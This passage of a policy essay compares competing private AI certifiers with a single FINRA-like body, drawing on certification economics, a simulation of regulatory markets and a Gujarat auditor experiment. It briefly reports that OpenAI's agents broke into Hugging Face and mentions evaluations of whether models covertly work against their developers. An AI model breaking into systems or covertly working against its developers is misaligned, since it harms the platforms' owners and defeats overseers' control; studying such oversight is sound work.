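# Competing private certifiers or a single self-regulatory body: the evidence and its bearing on frontier AI

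## What certifiers do and how their work can be organized

A certifier is a private body that checks a firm, product or system against a standard and issues a verdict that other people rely on. Certifiers test electrical appliances, accredit hospitals, audit company accounts and rate bonds. The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett noted in *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011) that private certifiers normally vouch for product quality in the United States, with food, prescription drugs and air transport as notable exceptions. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-safety certifier founded in 1894, tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and authorized its mark on 20 billion items.

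Governments that want private bodies to check firms have two main options. They can license several certifiers that compete for clients, or they can give the task to one body that every firm in the industry must join, as US securities brokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Lawmakers now face this choice for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Why people rely on a stranger's verdict

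Certifiers find work wherever buyers can neither see the quality of what they are buying nor test it cheaply. The standard example, which Barnett takes from the economist George Akerlof, is the used car. If half the cars of some model are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart, nobody will pay more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, buyers notice, and the price falls towards $4,000, a result economists call the lemons problem.

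With a believable inspection report, the owner of a good car can sell it for $10,000 instead of $4,000, so he would pay up to $6,000 for the report. The owner of a bad car would also pay up to $6,000 for a false report that his car is good, because it would raise his selling price by the same amount.

Reputation is supposed to keep the certifier honest, because once buyers learn that it also certifies bad cars, they stop paying extra for certified ones and its reports lose their value. Barnett thinks this works only in part. A rival needs years to build a reputation, and users face switching costs. A dominant certifier can therefore let its accuracy slip, up to the point where users would rather try an unknown competitor, inspect for themselves or leave the market. He counts the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, among many established certifiers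 that failed.

Insurers and regulators use certificates as well as buyers, and rely on them in place of their own inspections. An insurer has to price a policy on a building whose wiring it will never test (the "underwriters" in UL's name were fire insurers). A regulator may have legal authority over thousands of firms but only enough staff to visit a few dozen.

Government reliance changes the certifier's incentives, though. Where the law requires a certificate, a firm needs one to sell at all, whether or not its customers believe it. And where the danger falls on bystanders, customers may not care much how strict the certifier was. Concern for its reputation then does less to keep the certifier strict, so it needs a supervisor, the government agency that licenses or oversees certifiers and can overrule them.

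### Four choices that debates merge

A government that relies on private oversight has four decisions to make: how many bodies may certify, who selects the certifier for a given firm, who pays, and who writes the standard. It can make each decision separately, although arguments about private oversight tend to treat them as a single choice between competition and monopoly.

The AI proposals of 2026 already differ on the number of certifying bodies. California's SB 813 lets the state designate private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to assess AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and does not limit the work to one of them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a single body. But Barnett observes that mature certification markets converge on a handful of providers,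 so a law that admits twenty verifiers (certifiers whose clients are AI developers) may leave only three in the market.

Who chooses the certifiers is a separate question from how many there are. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators it had picked itself, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That same month a report for California's governor also favored having several evaluators but suggested that the state consider assigning them to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the worry behind this suggestion at a California Senate hearing, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be invited back.

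The party that pays a certifier need not be the one that selects it, although the common term "client-pays" describes an arrangement in which the firm under examination does both. The California report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so companies would evidently go on paying even if officials assigned the auditors. A single body can be funded by the firms it oversees too. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit that runs on member fees. Payment can also be in kind. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI had supplied free of charge, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

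Who writes the standard can matter more than any other choice in organizing certification, though it gets the least attention. UL has developed more than 1,300 safety standards and also tests products itself. Other certifiers apply standards written by someone else. TÜV India, for example, audited the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh against the code of conduct of a business initiative on working conditions. In 2013 the building collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. The code did not cover whether the building was structurally sound, so the auditors had no duty to examine this, as Faveri and Auld (2023) recount in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*. A stricter auditor, or one picked and paid by the government, would have applied the same code. An audit determines, with some level of confidence, whether a defined standard is met, so it will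 usually miss a danger that the standard leaves out.

Distinguishing the four choices also clarifies the most common objection to competition, certificate shopping. A firm shops when it chooses a certifier for its leniency, or tries several and uses only the favourable verdict. If enough firms shop, strict certifiers lose business, the others notice, and strictness falls across the whole market. This decline is a race to laxity, or in Faveri and Auld's more familiar phrase, a "race to the bottom". But firms can shop only if there are several certifiers and the client chooses among them. Evidence of shopping therefore supports assigning certifiers to clients as much as it supports having only one certifier, and anyone who cites it in favour of a single body still has to explain why assignment would not be enough.

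### From open competition to a single body

In practice the four choices tend to travel in bundles, and four bundles cover most of the field.

| Arrangement | Who may certify | Who selects | Who usually pays | Who usually writes the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Anyone | The firm | The firm | The certifier or a trade group | UL's safety mark |
| Licensed competition | Holders of a government license | The firm | The firm | Government, or certifiers with its approval | California's IVOs |
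| Assignment by government | Holders of a government license | A public agency | The firm or a common fund | Government | The option in California's 2026 report |
| Single compulsory body | One organization | Nobody, since there is no choice | All members, through fees | The body itself, under a supervisor | FINRA |

Under open competition, anyone can publish a standard and let firms that meet it display a mark. Certifiers face few legal requirements. The legal scholar Jeanne Fromer argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* that they can keep their standards vague, apply them inconsistently, and redefine them to shut out particular businesses. As well as being too lenient, a certifier with a valuable mark can be strict for bad reasons, and Fromer wants procedural rules and antitrust scrutiny to address this.

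Under licensed competition, the state decides who is competent and independent enough to certify, and it can revoke a certifier's license. The European Union uses this system for many products. Member states designate private "notified bodies", and the manufacturer picks one. Because clients still choose their certifier, the system depends on the state finding out about lax work and being willing to revoke a license over it.

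Assigning certifiers to developers removes that power and leaves the pool of certifiers in place. An agency could assign them by rotation, by lottery or by expertise. Certifiers would then have reason to please the agency instead of the client, which is an improvement only if the agency can recognize good work. The developer also loses the freedom to pick the specialist who knows its systems best. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for an intermediary to handle accreditation and funding. It objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that they select.

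The single compulsory body is usually a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body funded by an industry and supervised by government that writes and enforces rules for its members. It does much more than certify. FINRA, for example, writes and enforces conduct rules, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses individual professionals and resolves disputes, all under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research describes. An SRO can discipline a member when it finds a fault, whereas a certifier can withhold its certificate. Comparing FINRA's record with that of competing auditors therefore means comparing different powers as well as different numbers of bodies.

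Hassabis's plan, which made FINRA a common reference in AI policy, does not copy all of this. His proposed body would test models for dangerous capabilities under a board with an independent majority. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing would become a condition of entry to the US market only after the tests had proved effective, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. During the voluntary phase, the body would be a single certifier that writes its own tests and cannot compel anyone to take them. *Fortune* (2026) reported that the body would also design the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier". It would therefore decide which models fall under its own jurisdiction.

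Both designs leave open how much the government should do itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but denies that they can replace public oversight.

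### The case for each design

Supporters of competition argue that nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI system for a tendency to deceive its developers, and that several organizations with different methods will probably find out faster than one with an official protocol. Competing certifiers can also specialize. ITPro reported that, of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire analyses models during training runs. Competition should also hold down fees, which matters to small firms because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. Finally, a supervisor can dismiss a bad certifier only if another can take over its clients. If the only certifier fails, the government must either tolerate it or stop the checks.

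The argument for a single body begins with the shopping problem, which disappears when there is nowhere else to go. Scale comes next. Test environments, secure facilities and scarce experts cost about the same whether they serve one developer or eight, and competing verifiers would each have to pay for their own. A body that sees every developer's models and incidents can also notice that the same safeguard failed at three companies in a month. Rival verifiers, each under a duty of confidentiality to its own clients, might each see one odd event and think little of it. (A reporting rule could repair some of this without a merger.)

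Barnett's analysis raises problems for both competing certifiers and a single body. He argues that easier entry can weaken certifiers' incentive to be accurate, because a certifier with thin profits has little to lose if its reputation suffers. Barriers to entry preserve a protective margin of profit, which he calls a "rent cushion", but they also shelter incumbents that let their standards slip. His remedy is for certifiers to organize as nonprofits, mutuals or partnerships, whose managers have less to gain from cutting corners. He cautiously associates these forms with fewer failures. Either design can use them, and METR and FINRA are both nonprofits.

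### Why the question is live for AI, and what can answer it

Both designs gained powerful backers within a few months in 2026. Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, and within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed it in varying degrees. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. California chose the other design and signed its law on licensed verifiers in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. By November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor was backing recommendations for mandatory verification against baseline standards that the state, not the companies, would set. In Congress,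 the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would require independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Very little of this is settled, and the open details are largely the four choices above.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from other industries, and what it can prove depends on the method. Economic models show which assumptions lead to laxity, for instance about whether buyers can detect a lenient certifier, but not how large the effect is in any actual market. Field experiments can measure its size. Researchers change how auditors are appointed and paid for a randomly chosen group of firms, then check the auditors' findings against independent measurements. Because the groups are chosen at random, earlier differences between the firms are unlikely to explain the result. However,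 an experiment that changes selection and payment together cannot separate their effects.

Statistical studies, unlike experiments, cover whole industries over many years. They can also follow a market as a new certifier enters it. But their results are hard to interpret because firms choose their certifiers. If a lenient certifier's clients turn out worse, the certifier may have made them careless, or careless firms may have sought it out. Industry histories offer the weakest proof of cause, because we can't observe how the brokerage industry would have fared with competing certifiers instead of FINRA. They are still the best source on things that happen rarely or slowly, such as a disaster that the checkers missed or a supervisor that stopped paying attention. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so judging whether competition among verifiers would work there first requires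 estimating how many verifiers those developers could keep in business.

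## What economic models predict

Economists have built formal models of certifiers since the 1990s, mostly with auditors, testing laboratories and credit rating agencies in mind. The models reach opposite conclusions about competition, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much buyers can see, how much clients can hide, and what happens to a certifier caught lying. Those assumptions matter more than the conclusions because anyone can check them against a real market.

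### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that only the seller knows a product's quality, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly and at no cost, and must decide what to publish and what to charge. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a class of such markets, a monopolist certifier does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

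Some arithmetic shows why. A certifier that publishes exact scores attracts only sellers with something to show. The best it can do is charge 0.25, which the better half of sellers will pay, and that brings in 0.125 per seller on average. Now let it publish nothing but a list of its clients, and let buyers assume the worst about anyone missing from the list. A listed product sells for the average, 0.5, and an unlisted one for nothing, so every seller will pay a fee of nearly 0.5. The certifier earns about four times as much for telling buyers nothing they did not already know. (Where some products are worse than useless it has to turn those away, hence the minimal standard.)

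Competition upsets this arrangement. The seller of a 0.95 product gets only 0.5 under the list and would pay a rival to publish the real score. Once the sellers with the best products leave, the average quality of the rest falls, so the next-best leave too, and so on. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full revelation, which is the clearest argument in this literature for having more than one certifier.

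In practice, certifiers often publish coarse verdicts. *Coarse Grades* notes that UL gives manufacturers a pass/fail label and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. But UL has rivals, so monopoly cannot fully explain coarse verdicts. The exact energy figures on large appliances in the United States come from a label that the Federal Trade Commission requires. A government that wants detailed verdicts can order them from one certifier as easily as from several.

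Lizzeri also takes quality as given. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose it, which is closer to safety, where a developer decides how much to spend. In this model, the certifier gives sellers more reason to make good products, but quality is still lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

A certifier that reveals nothing has no favorable verdict to sell, so nobody will bribe it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point about Lizzeri's monopoly certifier. But when sellers choose their own quality, the certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest in it, and a favorable verdict then becomes worth a bribe.

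### Profits worth protecting

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asked when a certifier will refuse a bribe. In his model, one seller arrives each period. Before testing anything, the certifier may offer to sell a top score, and the seller may insist on an honest test instead. Buyers discover the true quality after use. Once they catch a false score, they never trust that certifier again, so the certifier weighs one bribe against all its future profits.

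Future money counts for less than present money. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, then a steady profit that starts next period is worth δ/(1−δ) times one period's profit. Strausz's condition for honesty, rearranged, is

δ/(1−δ) × (1−2p)(p−c) ≥ λ(1−p)

where p is the fee, c the cost of a test and 1−2p the share of sellers who pay for one. The left side is therefore the value of future honest business. On the right, 1−p is the largest bribe a poor seller would pay, and λ is the fraction of it that the certifier can enjoy. A cash bribe has a λ near 1. Arthur Andersen allegedly received lucrative side contracts from Enron instead, a clumsier form of payment with a lower λ.

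With free tests and cash bribes, a monopolist that charges its most profitable fee, 0.25, stays honest if δ is at least 0.857. If it shares the work equally with three others, each of the four needs a δ of at least 0.96, because the bribe is just as large but each certifier has only a quarter of the future business to lose. This is why Strausz calls honest certification a natural monopoly, even though testing has no economies of scale in his model.

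He also finds that honesty may require a fee above the ordinary monopoly price, since a higher fee reduces the largest bribe that a poor seller would offer. But the effect is too small to justify setting fees on this basis. In the example above, raising the fee from 0.25 to about 0.29 lowers the required δ only from 0.857 to 0.854.

In this model, price competition leaves only one certifier. Certifiers undercut each other until the fee is so low that only a certifier with all the work still gains more from honesty than from dishonesty. The survivor charges less than a monopolist protected by law might, because others could still undercut a higher fee. A statute that creates a single body also gives all the work to one certifier, but without rivals who could hold down the fee.

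Strausz assumes that buyers always detect a false score. A supervisor of AI verifiers would catch only some, so a more realistic test multiplies what the certifier would lose by the chance of losing it. The certifier stays honest if

(chance of losing its license for a false pass) × δ/(1−δ) × (yearly profit) > (gain from the false pass).

Take δ = 0.9, which makes δ/(1−δ) equal to 9, and an industry that earns $20 million a year in total.

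| Certifiers | Yearly profit of each | Chance of losing the license | Amount at stake for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $20M | 25% | $45M |
| Two | $10M | 25% | $22.5M |
| Four | $5M | 25% | $11.25M |
| One that the supervisor cannot spare | $20M | 5% | $9M |

A false pass worth $15 million would tempt each of the four certifiers, but not the monopolist or either of two certifiers. The calculation therefore supports having few certifiers, but not necessarily only one. Adding a second certifier still carries a risk, because rivals may cut fees. If competition halved the industry's profit, each of the two would have $11.25 million at stake, and the false pass would tempt them too.

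The last row of the table shows the serious problem with a single body. If closing the only certifier would halt every product release in the country, the supervisor will hesitate to do it, and the certifier knows this. At a 5% chance of losing its license, the monopolist has less at stake than any of four competitors who each face a 25% chance. A false pass worth $10 million would tempt only the monopolist, while one worth $15 million would tempt all of them. In general, a monopolist has more to lose than each of N equal competitors only if its chance of losing the license is more than 1/N of theirs. With four competitors at 25%, the break-even chance is 6.25%.

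The barriers to switching that Barnett describes make such a fall likely, because nobody can credibly threaten to drop a dominant certifier at once. Strausz points to Andersen, which lost its credibility and collapsed after Enron. But Andersen had large rivals ready to audit its clients, so its collapse is poor evidence of what would happen to a certifier without rivals.

A supervisor could use penalties short of closure that it would be willing to impose. If it catches a quarter of false passes, a fine above $60 million would deter a $15 million gain. But that is three years of the monopolist's profit, and a body funded by its members would presumably pass the cost on to the firms it was supposed to be checking. Dismissing the managers may work better, if the supervisor can find replacements.

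### Choosing the certifier and hiding the failures

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, lets clients choose their certifier, whereas the models discussed so far give them little say. Certifiers differ in how far they favor clients over users, and users know how far each one does. The owner of a technology therefore goes to the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade users. An owner with an obviously strong technology can use a lenient certifier, but one with a doubtful technology needs a strict certifier's approval. Strict certifiers keep clients because their approval is worth more, so the model predicts no race to laxity.

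That result depends on users being able to discount a lenient certifier's approval. A law that treats every licensed certifier's pass as equally good removes this check, so a developer that only wants permission to release will go to the most lenient one. Lerner and Tirole's reassuring conclusion therefore fits voluntary certification much better than certification required by law, unless insurers or large customers insist on a stricter certificate than the law does.

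Shopping for ratings can do harm even when every certifier is honest and none is lenient. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that rating agencies report exactly what they find. According to the summary in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop and take advantage of naive investors. Suppose three honest raters score a product out of 100, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, publishing only the best score overstates quality by 1.7 points on average. For a complicated product with a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement is 8.5 points. AI systems are surely among the more complicated products, so their ratings would be more exposed to this problem.

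The same applies to pass/fail verdicts. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe system 10% of the time, the certifiers err independently, and failed attempts stay hidden. A developer that takes an unsafe system to three certifiers fails to get a pass only if all three catch the problem, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Three tries therefore produce at least one false pass 27.1% of the time, and five tries do so 41.0% of the time.

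If every attempt is instead made public and one failure blocks release, the unsafe system has to pass all three certifiers, and the chance of that is 0.1%. But if each certifier also wrongly fails a safe system 10% of the time, at least one of the three will block it 27.1% of the time. Under a majority vote, both error rates are 2.8%, which looks better unless a false pass is far more harmful than a wrongful delay, as it may well be in frontier AI.

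All these figures depend on the certifiers making independent errors, but certifiers that use the same benchmarks will tend to miss the same things. The table shows the false-pass rate if the three certifiers share one verdict in half of all cases, and if they always do.

| Rule for three certifiers | Unsafe system passes, independent errors | Unsafe system passes, half shared | Unsafe system passes, fully shared | Safe system blocked, independent errors |
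|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pass counts, failures hidden | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Majority decides | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% | 2.8% |
| One failure blocks | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% | 27.1% |

Shared errors make shopping for a certifier less rewarding, because the second certifier often repeats the first one's verdict. But they weaken full disclosure as a safeguard much more. When half the errors are shared, the false-pass rate under full disclosure is about fifty times higher than when errors are independent, although the rate at which safe systems are wrongly blocked falls from 27.1% to 18.6%. Anyone who promises that three verifiers will catch nearly everything should first measure how often they make the same mistake.

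Users who know that developers shop for certificates can discount them for the average risk, but cannot tell a certificate obtained on the first try from one obtained on the third. If one system in five is unsafe and each developer makes a single attempt, 2.7% of certified systems are unsafe, compared with 6.4% if developers can make up to three hidden attempts. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with fully rational investors, who allow for the bias in pricing but still make worse decisions because the ratings are noisier. In its model, issuers have to disclose any rating that the market knows to exist, so the problem arises when investors are unsure whether an issuer obtained other ratings. A public register of every approach a developer makes to a verifier would remove that uncertainty at very little cost.

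### When two raters do worse than one

Bolton and colleagues model a market in which issuers can shop for ratings and rating agencies may lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand everyone's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If an agency gives a high rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, the agency loses its future profits.

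If a rating agency reports truthfully and its signals are right 80% of the time, it gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. With two such agencies, the chance of at least one good rating rises to 36%, and in most of those cases the two ratings disagree. An investor who saw both would realize that they cancel out, but the issuer buys only the good one, and trusting investors then put in too much money. Adding a second honest agency therefore leaves the market worse informed. Bolton and colleagues prove that, given enough trusting investors, one truthful agency is always better than two.

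If rating agencies inflate their ratings, one does as much harm as two, and the market would be better off with none. Two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates, so the comparison depends on whether competition makes agencies more or less likely to be honest. A lone agency has more to gain from inflating, because a first good rating is worth more to an issuer than a second and the agency can charge more for it, but it also has more future business to lose.

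In a two-period version, where the model itself determines that future business, the two forces cancel, so the condition for honesty is the same for one agency as for two, and monopoly always gives the better outcome. A two-period model cannot represent new agencies entering or standards declining slowly, and Bolton and colleagues note that no model of competing raters over an unlimited horizon existed at the time. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also found that agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. Economists have tested this prediction on the entry of a third large agency into bond rating.

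These results do not hold in every market. In an earlier model by the same three economists, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, banks recommended their own products, and competition unambiguously reduced overselling because each bank needed to set its products apart. Ratings differ because a client can buy one, both or neither.

In the ratings model, that freedom of the client causes more harm than the number of agencies does. If the law makes every issuer buy both ratings, an agency gets paid whatever it finds and the issuer has no rating to hide. Investors get two honest opinions, and the market reaches the best outcome that the agencies' accuracy allows, though the agencies might charge high fees because issuers could no longer refuse. Paying agencies in advance is a weaker remedy. It removes their reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still withhold a bad one unless disclosure is automatic.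 An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into the analysis, so someone has to inspect its methods.

The model also predicts more rating inflation for clients that bring an agency a lot of business, and during booms, when trusting investors are numerous and defaults are too rare to expose a bad rating. Both conditions fit frontier AI fairly well, and every client in that market is large.

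### What specialists would have to show

Supporters of competition say that rival certifiers can specialize, but none of the models above includes specialization. The claim can be stated in testable form. Suppose a system may have one of three kinds of flaw. A generalist certifier catches a flaw of any kind with probability g = 70%. A specialist catches flaws in its own field with probability s = 90% and other flaws with probability u = 40%.

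If a developer picks its specialist at random, the chance of catching the flaw is 56.7%, which is lower than with the generalist. A developer that knows its weak spot and wants an easy pass will avoid the relevant specialist, and the chance falls to 40%. A supervisor that sends each system to the right specialist raises the chance to 90%, but it would have to suspect the flaw in advance. Specialization therefore helps only if someone other than the developer matches systems to specialists, or if all three specialists must examine every system.

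If all three specialists test every system and err independently, they catch 96.4% of flaws, at three times the cost. Three generalists who also err independently would catch 97.3%. Specialists do better only if generalists tend to miss the same flaws as each other, which is plausible because people with the same broad training use similar methods. If generalists' errors were identical, three of them would still catch only 70%. A supervisor would therefore benefit from licensing specialists mostly because they miss different flaws.

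An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant known flaws in a set of systems, give specialists and generalists equal budgets, and record what each one finds and which flaws several of them miss. Market data could test whether developers avoid the specialists most likely to find their weaknesses. If they do, developers that later suffer a cybersecurity failure, for example, will have hired cybersecurity specialists less often than comparable developers. Even if specialists clearly did better, that would not establish the case for competition, because a single body can have specialized departments. Supporters of competition would also need to show that separate organizations find better methods than departments do.

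Specialization also weakens the incentive to be honest, because three specialists who divide the market each have only a third of its future profit to lose. Strausz uses "specialization" differently, to mean the advantage of an outside certifier that pools the reputations of many sellers. If m sellers take turns to bring out a product, a seller's own honest claims are believable only if the discount factor δ is at least (2/3)^(1/m). With ten sellers that threshold is 0.96, far above the roughly 0.854 that a single outside certifier needs. With two sellers it is only 0.816, so the outside certifier adds nothing. This reason for having an outside certifier is therefore weaker when there are fewer developers, but it doesn't account for harm to people who aren't buyers.

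### A simulation of private AI regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) is the only modeling paper here about AI. It studies how government should pay private regulators in "regulatory markets", where government sets targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. These regulators verify compliance and have some power to enforce it.

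Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing. A high-quality regulator has an extra cost of 1 unit and, in the main simulations, detects an unsafe company 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator has no extra cost and detects nothing. Companies race to release a new AI capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster that destroys their prize. Companies see the regulator's quality before they act, so a company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, meaning safe only when it faces a high-quality regulator.

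Under a "bounty" incentive, the government pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every regulator by default and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following.

| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
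|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row is the decisive case. Good testing makes conditional companies behave, so a regulator paid by bounty catches nobody and cannot recover its costs, however large the bounty. Under the vigilant scheme, the same regulator keeps its payment because the companies behave, while a lazy regulator loses it.

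Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly imitate whoever is doing well and occasionally try something new. They focus on a "dilemma zone", where society would prefer safe development but companies left alone would cut corners. Bounties change almost nothing there. Regulators stop investing and companies stay unsafe. Vigilant payments lead many regulators to invest, and unsafe behavior falls but does not vanish. The top row of the table shows why unsafe behavior returns. Once companies are safe regardless of who is watching, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one earns 0.2, so regulators grow lax until companies notice and cut corners again.

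Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government agency that regulates directly and has the same detection rate. The agency completely removes unsafe behavior from the dilemma zone. But the market does better overall, because the agency also slows companies in cases where society would rather they took the risk, whereas private regulators give up when they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues consider this failure a strength of the market, since nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new capability will be.

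Much of that advantage comes from the basic model's assumption that a disaster deprives the company of its prize but harms nobody else. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs imply that safe development is better for society only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. At four times as fast, the threshold is 75%. Few people would accept such risks from a system that could harm the public. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, they find that overregulation is no longer an important concern, which greatly weakens the main objection to the government agency.

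The simulation also does not test the kind of competition that could lead to certificate shopping. It matches companies to regulators instead of letting them choose, so it is closer to assignment by government than to licensed competition. It also leaves out capture. Bova and colleagues argue that companies would find it harder to collude with many regulators than with one, but they do not model this, and they expect that companies free to negotiate fees would pay more to regulators likely to judge them favorably. The simulation's fifty companies, which learn by imitation, also poorly represent a handful of well-advised laboratories that can work out the regulator's incentives for themselves.

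The vigilant scheme also requires government to find the unsafe companies that private regulators missed, which is a demanding condition. The model assumes that government always finds them. If it finds only a fraction m, a lazy regulator facing conditional companies keeps its payment the rest of the time, so diligence is profitable only if the payment multiplied by m exceeds 1, the extra cost of good testing. At a payment of 1.2, government would have to find more than five in six of the missed companies. If it found only half, it would have to pay each regulator more than 2 units, over twice the extra cost of good testing.

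## Experiments that changed who appoints and pays the auditor

Models can explain why a certifier might lie to please a client, but only data from real audits can show how often this happens and whether different rules would prevent it. The best data come from a two-year randomized trial of factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conducted with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

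### An audit for less than it costs to do one

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose a certified audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

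This was licensed competition with safeguards that were strong on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

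### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A control group of 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund that they had raised themselves, so the plant neither set the fee nor paid it.
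- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

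Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some control plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare audit reports with independent readings in both groups.

Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit; the colleges put 19% there. An invented reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one.

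Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed compliance. Random assignment and the other changes cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit, and adjusting for this lowered the estimated reduction to 19 points.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, and they reported differently depending on who had appointed them. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants. The improvement therefore can't have come from the trial attracting more honest or competent auditors.

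About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above the limits. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported truthfully. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

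The pollution result is less secure than the result on honesty, since a few very dirty control plants account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% for "air and water pollutants". The percentage is easier to grasp than standard deviations, but it doesn't show that the result for air was weak.

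### Which of the changes mattered

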